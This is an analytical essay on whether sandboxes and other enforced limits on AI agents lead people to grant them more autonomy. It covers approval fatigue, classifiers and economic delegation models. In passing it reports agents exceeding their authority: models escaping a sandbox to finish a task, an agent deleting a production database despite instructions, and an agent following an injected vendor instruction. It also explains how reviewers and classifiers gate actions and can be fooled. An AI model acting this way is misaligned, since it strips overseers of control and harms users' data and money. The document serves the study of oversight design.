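# Do hard external constraints on AI agents increase the autonomy people grant them?

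## The claim and how it could be tested

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that uses tools to act on someone's behalf, for example by running programs, editing files, sending messages or making payments. Its users have to decide how much it may do without asking. Many companies that build agents say that firm limits on what an agent can access lead people to let it do more without asking. If they are right, this safety measure also makes agents more useful. However, a visible limit could make people careless about the harms it does not stop.

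A developer might use Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to fix a bug. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, by default, the agent asks before it runs a command or modifies a file. These requests, which a human must allow or refuse one at a time, are called approval prompts. The agent lists some files, runs the tests, edits a function and runs the tests again, and the developer clicks "approve" at nearly every step. As the prompts pile up, the developer pays less attention to each one, which is known as approval fatigue.

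Now the developer switches on a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. The operating system blocks any write outside the project folder, and the developer has allowed no network addresses. The model and the task have not changed, but commands now run without an approval prompt, so the developer can leave the agent unattended.

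Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes two modes with identical restrictions on files and network access. In one, sandboxed commands run automatically, while in the other the developer still approves every command. The restrictions therefore don't give an agent more autonomy by themselves. The claim is that they lead people to grant it more.

### Hard and soft constraints

Granted autonomy is what a person or organisation lets an agent do without asking, as distinct from what the agent is able to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes the same distinction. It treats autonomy as a design decision, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has separate settings for the two. The sandbox mode sets "What Codex can do technically", and the approval policy sets when it must ask.

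A hard external constraint is a limit that something outside the AI model enforces and that the agent cannot lift itself. A sandbox is one example. A missing credential is another, since an agent that never receives a password cannot leak it. A soft constraint is an instruction, a training effect or a model-based check that makes an action less likely, sometimes much less likely, but does not rule it out. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports results from a test of prompt injection, in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on single attempts and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts.

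A spending cap enforced by a bank is a hard constraint, because the bank declines any payment above the cap whatever the agent's reasons. The same cap is soft if it is only written into the agent's instructions, and the bank's cap is no longer hard if the agent has a login that can raise it.

An approval prompt is harder to classify. Ordinary software outside the model blocks the action until someone answers, so the agent cannot skip the question. But the person may approve anything, so the prompt doesn't rule out any action. It makes most sense to count it as supervision, of the kind that hard limits are supposed to make unnecessary.

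Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a second agent that approves or refuses any Codex action that would cross the sandbox boundary. This reviewer is separate from the working agent, as a hard constraint would be, but it relies on judgement and is sometimes wrong. It refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, a form of overreach, meaning agent actions that go beyond what the user authorised. Testers who tried to fool it also got some commands through. Trębacz and colleagues write of "few deterministic guarantees". Auto-review is a soft constraint that decides the exceptions to a hard one, so the boundary as a whole is only as reliable as the reviewer.

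"Hard" describes who can lift a limit, and a hard limit can still be badly built. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task. The Claude Code sandbox can also simply fail to start, perhaps because a software package is missing. By default, Claude Code then shows a warning and runs the commands without the sandbox. A developer who misses the warning will think the commands are still sandboxed.

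Every constraint also has a coverage, the set of harms it prevents or caps. A harm is uncovered if it can still happen while the constraint works as designed. In the developer's case, the agent cannot send the source code to a stranger, but it can still delete a week of unsaved work inside the project folder or write a subtly broken function that the developer later ships to customers.

### Three versions of the claim

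In the mechanical version, the limit replaces some of the approvals that a human used to give. Once the operating system refuses every write outside the folder, the software doesn't need to ask about each write inside it. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex "can keep moving without stopping for confirmation" within the boundaries. Nobody has to change their mind for this to happen. Where a product ties the limit to fewer prompts, this version is nearly true by construction, and the open question is how many prompts disappear.

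The behavioural version of the claim is that people choose to hand over more because constraints limit the worst case. OpenAI says that enforced limits make it "easier to let Codex work independently", and Anthropic says that "A tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight." Both companies sell agents, and much of the support from elsewhere concerns what people say they would do. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, but did not observe anyone granting permissions. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 81.3% said so when the access had a clearly bounded scope.

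There is also reason to expect a modest effect. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) draws on earlier work that traces willingness to delegate to four factors: motivation, difficulty, risk and trust. Trust had the strongest correlation with people's preferences. A hard limit lowers the risk but does not change how trustworthy the agent is, so if people decide mainly on how good they think the agent is, a sandbox may affect their decisions less than its makers hope. A hard limit could also work by increasing perceived control, a user's sense of being able to determine what the agent does. That sense might grow even if the limit barely reduces the worst possible harm.

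Some of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they pay less attention to permission requests when a sandbox surrounds the agent. This is a sensible way to save effort on harms that the sandbox stops, but for other harms it may be complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its failure rate warrants. Research on driving and aviation has a related term, risk compensation, for behaving less carefully because a safety measure is present. Both can be judged against calibrated trust, which matches how reliable a system is at the task in question, whereas overtrust exceeds that reliability. So more delegation under a limit would confirm the behavioural version of the claim but would not settle whether anyone is safer.

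In the institutional version of the claim, firms and regulators decide how much autonomy agents get. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. This supports the claim less than it seems to, because the company also credits better training and safeguards, which are largely soft, and points to the growing downside of not using agents. Its database example supports the claim more clearly, because a firm can deploy an agent that only reads the data "far more broadly" than one that can change live systems. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* sets the rule for the company's own staff that the agent should be productive inside a bounded environment and that higher-risk actions should stop for review.

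Public bodies are more cautious. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) suggests that organisations limit an agent's tools and access to external systems at the planning stage. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from four other countries, advises organisations to consider lower-risk alternatives to agents for repetitive work. Advice to set limits before deployment is compatible with the institutional version of the claim, but it isn't evidence that a regulator permitted more because of those limits.

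*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) gives this version a formal shape. Institutions already delegate by ratifying rules instead of individual acts, and the paper proposes the same for agents through a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that pass four tests: semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional. Inside the envelope the agent acts, at its edge the agent asks, and outside it the agent escalates or abstains. Often a system can only estimate whether an action *a* passes. The rule then authorises *a* when

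Pr(*a* passes all four tests) ≥ α(*R*(*a*)),

where *R*(*a*) is the severity of the action and the threshold α never falls as severity rises. However official the rule behind it, an envelope that rests on such an estimate is a soft constraint, because the estimate can be wrong.

### Measuring granted autonomy

Researchers can measure how much autonomy people grant an agent by looking at permission settings, such as the share of sessions run on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without approval prompts. They can also record which folders and accounts the agent can access, how much money it can use, how much time passes between human inputs, and how closely people review what the agent proposes or has done.

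In the opening case, two of these measures move in opposite directions. Before the sandbox, the agent could reach the whole machine, subject to approval, and the developer gave it input every few seconds. Now it can write to only one folder but runs while the developer is at lunch. Its access has narrowed and the time between human inputs has grown, so whether the developer grants "more autonomy" depends on which measure a study uses. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives an extreme example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs all day in the background with no supervision.

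Review of an agent's code also needs to be measured separately from review of its actions. In a survey of 203 developers, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code also said they often let one or more kinds of action pass without looking closely. A study that measured only code review would class these people as strict supervisors. Outside programming, the 289 US adults surveyed for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) distinguished between how much of a task an AI should carry out, how much it should lead, and who should have final authority, which a single scale of delegation would blur together.

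Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures time between inputs by the length of a turn, from when Claude Code starts work until it stops, and calls this an imperfect proxy for autonomy. Turns get shorter when the model is faster and longer when tasks are harder, whether or not users trust the model more.

### Other reasons autonomy might rise

Suppose the measures agree and autonomy has gone up. Hard limits may have had nothing to do with it.

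Experience may also lead people to grant agents more autonomy. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Part of this increase may come from users changing a cautious default to suit their preferences. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped monitoring it.

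Better models may also explain some of the increase in autonomy. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models cannot explain all of it, because the longest turns among all users lengthened smoothly rather than jumping with each new release. The user base also doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so a February average covers a different mix of users than a January one.

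People can give an agent more autonomy for convenience, even while removing its limits. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated Codex users switch to full access, which removes the sandbox along with the prompts, and that a sizable minority at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". These users wanted the interruptions to stop. A sandbox that runs commands automatically would also have done this, and an observer could then wrongly conclude that they granted more autonomy because they trusted the sandbox.

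Selection is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because people choose their own limits. Cautious people may choose both a sandbox and close supervision, which would make limits look as if they reduce autonomy. Enthusiasts may install a sandbox because they have already decided to let the agent run overnight, which would make limits seem to increase autonomy more than they do. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) shows how widely temperaments vary by contrasting the programmer Simon Willison, who considers a sandbox the only credible solution, with Peter Steinberger, who gives one assistant full access to everything on all his computers. Wu and colleagues tested 110 pairings of the autonomy developers grant in an activity with a safeguard they use, and found no significant association in any of them. This is some evidence against the behavioural version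 of the claim but does not refute it, since the effects of cautious and enthusiastic adopters could cancel each other out.

### An experiment on the behavioural version

Random assignment removes selection bias. Researchers would recruit people who already use agents, give them all the same tasks, and independently randomise whether a limit is in force and whether participants are told there is one.

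| | Participants hear of a limit | Participants hear of no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in force | Belief and protection | Protection only |
| No limit in force | Belief only | Neither |

All four groups must start with the same approval settings and be free to change them. If the sandbox switched off prompts automatically, the experiment would test the mechanical version of the claim. The groups in the right-hand column should get an irrelevant notice of equal length, in case any official-looking notice reassures people.

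The experiment has to hold the agent's reliability constant, which it can do by using a scripted agent that makes the same mistakes in the same order for everyone. It also has to hold participants' beliefs about reliability constant, because a participant who hears of a sandbox may conclude that the agent is dangerous. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) suggests a calibration phase in which participants first see how the assistant did on similar tasks. It also proposes recording trust ratings alongside what people actually delegate, to find where the two differ.

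The behavioural version predicts more delegation in the left-hand column. If the "belief only" group delegates as much as the group with a real limit, then an advertised limit that has silently failed is as persuasive as a working one. An enforced limit becomes apparent the first time it blocks something, so the choices participants make before then give the cleanest comparison.

To measure safety, the script should contain some mistakes that the limit would stop and others that it would not. Harm from the second kind could rise in the left-hand column because participants delegated more work or because they checked each piece less carefully. Researchers would need both the total harm and the rate per delegated action, since only a higher rate suggests less careful checking. The "belief only" group requires deception, so researchers would have to use disposable machines and tell participants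 the truth afterwards. Participants still need something to lose, such as part of their payment, or the worst case won't matter to them. The study would have to run for weeks, because habits of approval form over many sessions.

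## Why a cap on losses can make delegation worthwhile

The behavioural version of the claim, that people choose to hand over more once constraints limit the worst case, has a simple economic rationale. Supervising an agent takes time, while leaving it alone risks a loss. Suppose supervision costs *c* per task and catches every failure. An unsupervised agent fails with probability *p*, and each failure costs *L*. A user who cares only about average costs should leave the agent alone when

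*pL* < *c*.

If a task costs 20 dollars to supervise and the agent has a 0.5% chance of a failure that would cost 50,000 dollars, the expected loss without supervision is 250 dollars, so the user supervises. If a hard limit caps the loss at 1,000 dollars, the expected loss falls to 5 dollars and the user delegates, even though the agent is as reliable as before.

Any cap below 4,000 dollars would have changed the decision. A cap of 5,000 dollars would have cut the expected loss by 90% but left the decision the same, because 25 dollars is still more than 20. To change the decision without a cap, the developer would have to reduce the failure rate, *p*, from 0.5% to below 0.04%. Soft constraints lower *p* but leave the full loss possible. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes.

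The cap saves the user 15 dollars a task, because without it the user would have supervised for 20 dollars rather than delegate at an expected loss of 250 dollars. It also raises the expected damage from zero to 5 dollars a task, since supervision caught every failure. The user is right to delegate but will see more accidents than before.

### Partial supervision and repeated errors

Users can also review some of an agent's actions and skip the rest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this choice with the share *a* of actions that nobody reviews. Reviewing an action costs *c*, and an unreviewed action does expected harm *h*. The harm grows as *a* rises, because errors spread through later actions that nobody reviewed either. The average cost per action is

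*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + β*a*),

where β measures how strongly errors spread. If β is zero, this reduces to the threshold rule, and the user should review everything or nothing. Otherwise the best share is (*c* − *h*)/(2β*h*), or the nearest value between 0 and 1. If we treat the task above as a single action, the cap lowers *h* from 250 to 5 dollars. With β at 1.5, the best share of unreviewed actions goes from 0 to 1. With β at 3 it goes from 0 to one half. Nobody has estimated these parameters for a real deployment, so the formula shows the shape of the trade-off and little more.

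An invented case from the same book shows how repeated errors weaken a cap. A manufacturer lets a purchasing agent place orders of up to 50,000 rupees each. One vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to ignore a rival, and the agent follows it, placing forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. Every order is within the cap, but forty orders can commit up to 2 million rupees. The *L* in the threshold rule therefore has to be the total loss that can build up before someone notices, and a limit on each order does not cap that total.

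The decision to delegate can also vary between steps of a task. In *The Stochastic Gap* (2026), an agent acts alone at some steps and escalates to a human at others. Escalating costs extra, while acting alone brings a penalty whenever the agent is wrong. A cap that lowers the penalty makes it worthwhile to let the agent act alone at more steps.

*p* may also change over time. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's earlier errors help to predict its later ones, both in logs of coding agents and in a benchmark of multi-step tasks. The evidence is thin, since the coding sessions tested contained only 52 errors and Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. If errors do cluster, a user with a 1,000-dollar cap should start supervising again once the chance of failure passes 2%. Yan and colleagues therefore treat permissions and separate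 environments as the first line of defence, and supervision that adapts to recent errors as a way to handle the remaining risk.

### Delegating to an agent with a known bias

The failures discussed so far were accidents, but an agent can also work reliably towards a goal that differs slightly from its user's. Economists call this the delegation problem. A principal, the party who delegates, faces an agent who knows more but has different preferences. The principal cannot pay the agent according to its decisions or check whether they were right, but can restrict which decisions the agent may make. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, credits the economist Bengt Holmström with introducing the problem in 1977.

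The theory concerned human agents, but it suits software rather well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that an AI agent has no interests of its own but still diverges from its principal's wishes, partly because nobody can specify an objective completely. For example, an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them without solving the problem. Incentive pay cannot correct this, so the principal has to rely on monitoring and constraints.

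For example, a shop owner might have an agent set the advertising budget each week. The right budget, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, in thousands of dollars. The agent can work out θ from sales data that the owner has no time to study. If the agent spends *y*, the owner's loss is (*y* − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The agent aims for θ + *b*, which is always too high by *b*.

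If the owner keeps the decision, the best choice is the average, 1/2. The expected loss is then the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the owner delegates freely, the agent spends *b* too much every week and the loss is *b*².

The owner can also delegate with a cap. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give the condition for the best one: it should equal the average right decision in the cases where the cap binds. A cap of *k* binds whenever θ is above *k* − *b*, and the average θ in those cases is (*k* − *b* + 1)/2. Setting this equal to *k* gives

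*k* = 1 − *b*.

This cap binds when θ is above 1 − 2*b*. Below that point, which is where θ falls with probability 1 − 2*b*, the agent overspends by *b* and the loss is *b*². Above it, the agent spends 1 − *b*, the midpoint of the remaining range. The error there runs evenly from −*b* to *b*, and integrating its square adds 2*b*³/3. The total expected loss is

*b*²(1 − 2*b*) + 2*b*³/3 = *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

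Free delegation beats no delegation only if the bias *b* is below about 0.289 (*b*² < 1/12), whereas capped delegation does so for every bias below 0.5.

| Bias *b* | Loss with no delegation | Loss with free delegation | Loss with the best cap | Best cap | How often the cap binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.9 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.8 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.7 | 60% |
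| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.5 | 100% |

At a bias of 0.4, the agent would overspend by 400 dollars every week. Delegating without a cap would give the owner a loss of 0.160, almost twice the 0.083 from ignoring the agent. A cap of 600 dollars reduces the loss to 0.075, which makes delegating slightly better than not delegating. The agent still gains little freedom, because it spends exactly 600 dollars in 80% of weeks.

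A cap therefore extends delegation to agents with a bias between 0.289 and 0.5, which would otherwise get none. It reduces the autonomy of agents with a smaller bias, because the owner would give them free rein if no cap were available but does better by using one.

Which effect dominates depends on the agents and on how one measures autonomy. Suppose biases are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Without caps, 58% of agents receive any authority, and with caps practically all of them do. But the share of decisions in which an agent does exactly what it aims to do falls from 58% to 50%. Caps therefore increase autonomy if it is measured by the number of delegated tasks, but reduce it if it is measured by the number of unconstrained decisions. Gong (2026) explains the value of limits by the first measure, arguing in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that agents become economically useful as people can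 safely delegate more actions to them, not by having as much autonomy as possible.

### How far the result extends

Later work showed that the cap also arises in more general models. Melumad and Shibano (1991) let the bias vary with θ and found that permitting an unbroken range of decisions remains best unless the bias is very sensitive to θ, when the principal should permit only two options. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, characterised the best set of permitted decisions more generally and showed that it is an unbroken range when preferences are sufficiently aligned. In *Delegated Contracting* (2025), a principal worried about overspending lets a delegate choose which contracts to offer, up to a maximum. Delegates with a mild bias choose as if they were unconstrained, while the rest all choose the maximum.

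For delegation to be worthwhile, the agent's preferred decision has to depend on the facts. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) considers agents that prefer the same decision in every situation. An advertising agent that always wanted the largest possible budget would spend up to the cap every week, regardless of the sales data. The owner would learn nothing from its choices and might as well set the budget directly.

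A further complication is that the agent may have to gather information first, and Ball and Gao point out that an agent with little control over a decision has little reason to investigate it. The best restriction may then forbid the agent's favourite default choice as well as very high ones, so that the agent has to find out which alternative is right. Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, find that choosing an agent with somewhat different beliefs is typically better than restricting its choices, because an agent that is initially less certain investigates more. Both results assume that the agent weighs the effort of investigating against its own benefit, and it is unclear how well this describes software, whose thoroughness depends on its training and computing budget.

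The shop owner's calculation also assumes that the owner knows the size of the bias, bears the whole loss, and has a cap that never fails. These assumptions often don't hold for users of AI agents.

In the threshold example, if the 1,000-dollar cap fails in a fraction *q* of the cases where it should bind, the expected loss rises from 5 to 5 + 245*q* dollars. Delegation stops being worthwhile once *q* exceeds about 6%.

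Damage can also exceed the cap when agents pass work to other agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calculates that if each handover loses 3% of the user's intent, a chain of five agents loses about 14% and a chain of ten about 26%. The book proposes giving each agent no more authority than the one before it, so that the original limit still bounds the damage at the end of the chain.

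### When the agent's alignment is unknown

Economists had started to relax the assumption that the principal knows the agent's bias before AI agents made doing so urgent. For example, *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) studies a principal who is uncertain about the agent's preferences. Recent work on AI goes further and allows for an agent that may be hostile.

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) model a designer who decides which patients to treat. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer knows what share of patients need treatment and chooses which patient attributes to reveal to an AI. The AI then reports how those attributes relate to the need for treatment. A hostile AI can lie, but only in ways consistent with the share the designer knows.

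Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the designer reveals an attribute that splits patients into a group of 40% and a group of 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this. The designer treats them and earns 0.4 per patient on average. In the worst case, the smaller group still contains exactly the patients who need treatment, but the AI reports that two thirds of the larger group need it. The designer treats that whole group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient on average. Without the AI, the designer would treat nobody and earn 0.

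The designer can limit the damage by revealing less. If 25% of patients need treatment and the revealed attribute separates only 1% of patients from the rest, a hostile AI can cause at most 1% to be treated wrongly, but an aligned AI can help at most 1%. As the designer reveals more, the best case improves and the worst case deteriorates at the same constant rate. A designer who puts more than half the weight on the best case should therefore reveal everything useful. One who puts less than half on it should reveal nothing, so a partial limit would not persuade a distrustful designer to delegate.

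This result conflicts with the opening example because the 1,000-dollar cap reduced only the loss from a failure, while withholding information also reduces the value of a finished task. A hard limit therefore makes delegation more attractive when it reduces harm by a larger proportion than it reduces useful work.

In the model, some designers should still choose partial limits. When between a third and two thirds of a group need treatment, the designer's trade-off worsens beyond a certain point, and a designer with intermediate weights should set the limit at that point. An organisation that cannot accept more than a fixed loss would also choose a partial limit, the loosest one that keeps the worst-case loss within that amount. Many firms may be more like this organisation than like a designer who weighs averages.

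In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask how aligned an agent must be before it is reasonable to delegate to it. They prove that being willing to delegate every kind of decision requires near-perfect alignment. Delegating one kind of decision can be reasonable even if the agent is moderately misaligned, as long as it is accurate enough or has enough "reach", meaning access to options the principal lacks. These results favour limits that confine an agent to one context.

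Their example of reach also shows how such a limit can defeat its purpose. A principal can open any of three boxes with uncertain payoffs, and an agent can open the same three and two better ones. Both open a box only if its average payoff is at least zero. Across the boxes available to each, the principal earns 0.67 on average and the agent earns 1.9, so the principal should delegate even if the agent charges a fee of 1. If a rule restricts the agent to the principal's three boxes, the agent no longer has an advantage, and the fee makes delegation a mistake. An agent's wider reach can also include options far worse than any the principal has, and a useful limit removes those while leaving the better ones available.

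Users can also learn how reliable an agent is. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) models an AI's authority as a weight between 0 and 1. The organisation acts on a blend of the AI's recommendation and an independently validated one, and adjusts the weight as evidence arrives. In simulations, this policy did best when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. When quality was persistently poor, a simpler rule that immediately pulled decisions towards the validated recommendation did better. Herrmann and colleagues caution that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. A cap on losses helps because a user who loses 1,000 dollars per failure can afford to learn from far more failures than one who loses 50,000.

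### What limits cost

Even the best cap blocks some useful actions. With a bias of 0.4 and a cap of 600 dollars, the shop spends too little on advertising in the 40% of weeks when the right budget is above the cap. In the threshold example, the cap saves 15 dollars a task, but that saving disappears if the cap blocks legitimate work in one task out of ten and each blockage costs the user 150 dollars.

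A limit does less harm when the agent can ask for an exception. *Toward a Science of Intent* describes an agent that rebooks business trips. It acts alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than 200 (the example gives no currency). If the fare rises by more, it has to escalate. When an urgent trip would raise the fare by 250, someone can take a few minutes to approve it so that the traveler doesn't miss a meeting.

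Setting up a limit also takes work. If that work costs 300 dollars, the user in the threshold example needs 20 tasks to recover the cost. Someone who uses an agent for five tasks a year may reasonably keep supervising it, however good the limit is. Heavy users would therefore adopt limits first, whatever effect limits have on their trust in the agent.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* borrows a spending limit from information security research. Under broad assumptions, an organisation should spend no more than about 37% of an expected loss on preventing it. For an expected loss of 250 dollars, the limit is about 92 dollars a task. That is too high here, because the user can already avoid the loss by supervising for 20 dollars and should pay at most 15 for the cap. The book also notes that the law requires human involvement in some decisions, such as certain ones with legal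 effects on a person, however much a cap would save.

Losses that fall on other people are a more serious problem for this calculation. Suppose a failure still costs 50,000 dollars in total, but the user bears only 1,000 and the user's customers bear the rest. The user's expected loss is 5 dollars, as it was under the cap, so the user delegates. The total expected loss is still 250 dollars. A contract that limits the user's liability can increase delegation as much as a sandbox that limits the damage, but it may also encourage carelessness, which economists call moral hazard.

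The usual remedies are to make the user liable for the harm or to regulate the action in advance. Liability requires tracing the harm to its cause, which is difficult with agents. In the case of the forty orders, the vendor's page, the model, the purchasing authority and the monthly review all contributed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore treats a record of what the agent saw and did as a precondition for any liability rule.

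### Authority on paper and authority in practice

The threshold rule assumed that supervision catches every failure, but *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why it often doesn't. The paper distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A principal with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But if the principal knows little about the options, and the two parties' interests are not too far apart, the principal does better to accept the subordinate's proposal than to pick an alternative blindly, which leaves the subordinate with real authority.

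In their model, the principal and the agent each have some probability of learning enough to judge the options. Suppose the principal's is 10% and the agent's is 90%. The principal has the right to decide every case but makes an informed choice in only 10% of them. In 81%, the principal is uninformed and the agent is informed, so the agent's proposal goes through. In the remaining 9%, neither knows enough and nothing happens.

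Overload and urgency shift real authority further towards the agent. A developer who supervises ten coding agents at once has less time to understand each request than one who supervises a single agent. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that an AI system can also acquire real authority by selecting the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep the final sign-off.

Weak supervision changes the threshold rule. If the user catches only a fraction *d* of failures, supervision is worth its cost only when

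*dpL* > *c*.

If the expected loss is 250 dollars and supervision costs 20, supervision is worthwhile only if the user catches at least 8% of failures. Someone who approves requests without reading them catches fewer than that, so the supervision costs more than it saves. Dropping it saves 20 dollars but still leaves an expected loss of about 250, so this user needs a cap on losses or a different way of doing the task.

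When a user whose agent already decides almost everything in practice replaces approval prompts with a hard limit, the agent gains formal authority over everything inside the limit but little real authority. A count of approval prompts would show a large increase in granted autonomy, even though the agent already had most of that autonomy.

A hard limit gives the user real authority over the actions it blocks. If a bank declines every payment above 1,000 dollars, the account holder's control over those payments no longer depends on paying attention or being informed. Aghion and Tirole also mention in a footnote that a principal might bring a subordinate's choices closer to the principal's interests by enforcing rules that restrict what the subordinate can do. If a limit removes the proposals that would harm the user most, approving the rest without much thought becomes less dangerous.

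## How enforced limits take the place of step-by-step approval

Many users of coding agents approve most requests without much thought. The companies that make the agents have responded by taking these decisions away from the user, either with a hard constraint (a sandbox) or a soft one (a second AI model that allows or blocks each action). If both let an agent work longer without asking for approval, hard limits don't account for all of the extra autonomy.

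### One command under three regimes

Suppose a coding agent is about to run `python3 setup.py`, which installs the software the agent is working on. The script writes files to the project folder and downloads a package from the internet.

With approval prompts, Claude Code shows the developer a command and waits for them to allow or refuse it. If the command runs a script, the developer sees only one line of text, not the code inside the script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives such a command as an example of a prompt that looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. If the developer refuses, the agent may propose a slightly different command. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

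With a sandbox, Claude Code starts the script without anyone judging the command first, and the operating system checks what the script tries to do against limits the developer or an administrator set earlier. The script can write to the project folder but not outside it. The same limits apply to every program the script starts, so it matters less that nobody has read the script. Network traffic passes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that allows connections only to approved addresses. If the package server's address is approved, the installation finishes without prompting the developer.

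If the server isn't on the list, the connection fails and the developer gets a notification. According to Anthropic, the developer can then deny the request, allow it once or add the address permanently. An administrator can remove this choice and keep unlisted addresses blocked. The agent can also request to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, which triggers an ordinary approval prompt unless the settings forbid such exceptions.

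The third regime is auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026. A classifier, a second model that allows or blocks actions, checks the command before it runs. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the output because it could contain an attacker's instructions. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If that check flags the command, the classifier reasons through the case before deciding. File reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier.

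If the classifier blocks the installation, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. The developer doesn't have to do anything unless the agent asks for help or the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. After that many blocks, the decisions go back to a human, or the session ends if the agent is running without a user interface.

The sandbox and the classifier therefore stop different things. In one of Anthropic's incident examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code repository, and the agent set about deleting branches on the shared server. A sandbox that allows connections to that server would treat the deletion like any other request. The classifier should block it, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

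### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's usage data showed that people accepted about 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts. A careful reviewer would do the same if 93% of the requests were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people were careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of approval prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. People evidently do object to some proposals, although they may reject a plan for many reasons besides danger.

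An experiment in the same article provides better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as approval fatigue would predict. But testers who approve everything quickly may also get through more prompts, which could explain part of the difference. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so developers at work may be more careful.

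In the threshold example, supervision was worthwhile only if it caught at least 8% of failures. The testers caught at least that share early in a session, but not after 50 prompts. Replacing late prompts with a sandbox would therefore sacrifice little protection.

People report paying more attention than this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of those who answered the questions on permissions said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The gap between 47.7% and 13.6% is a reason to distrust surveys as evidence of how closely people supervise agents, though it doesn't measure self-deception, because the two figures come from different groups of people.

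Approval prompts can also lead people to remove supervision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports the user had switched on auto-approve, and in 31 the prompt did not explain the command's effect on files. All the reports involve harm, so they can't show how often people use auto-approve without harm.

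### What the 84% figure measures

Anthropic introduced a sandbox for Claude Code in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). Until then, Claude Code had asked for approval before running most commands, apart from a few harmless ones such as displaying a file. Anthropic found that the sandbox cut approval prompts by 84% in internal use.

A task that used to produce 100 prompts would now produce 16. This confirms that limits replace approvals, but it is little evidence that people give the agent more autonomy, because the number of prompts would fall by the same amount if developers gave it the same tasks as before. To show that people's behaviour changes, Anthropic would have to show that those with a sandbox hand over harder work, or leave the agent alone for longer, than similar people without one. The company's staff also know the product unusually well, and their projects may suit the sandbox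 better than other people's.

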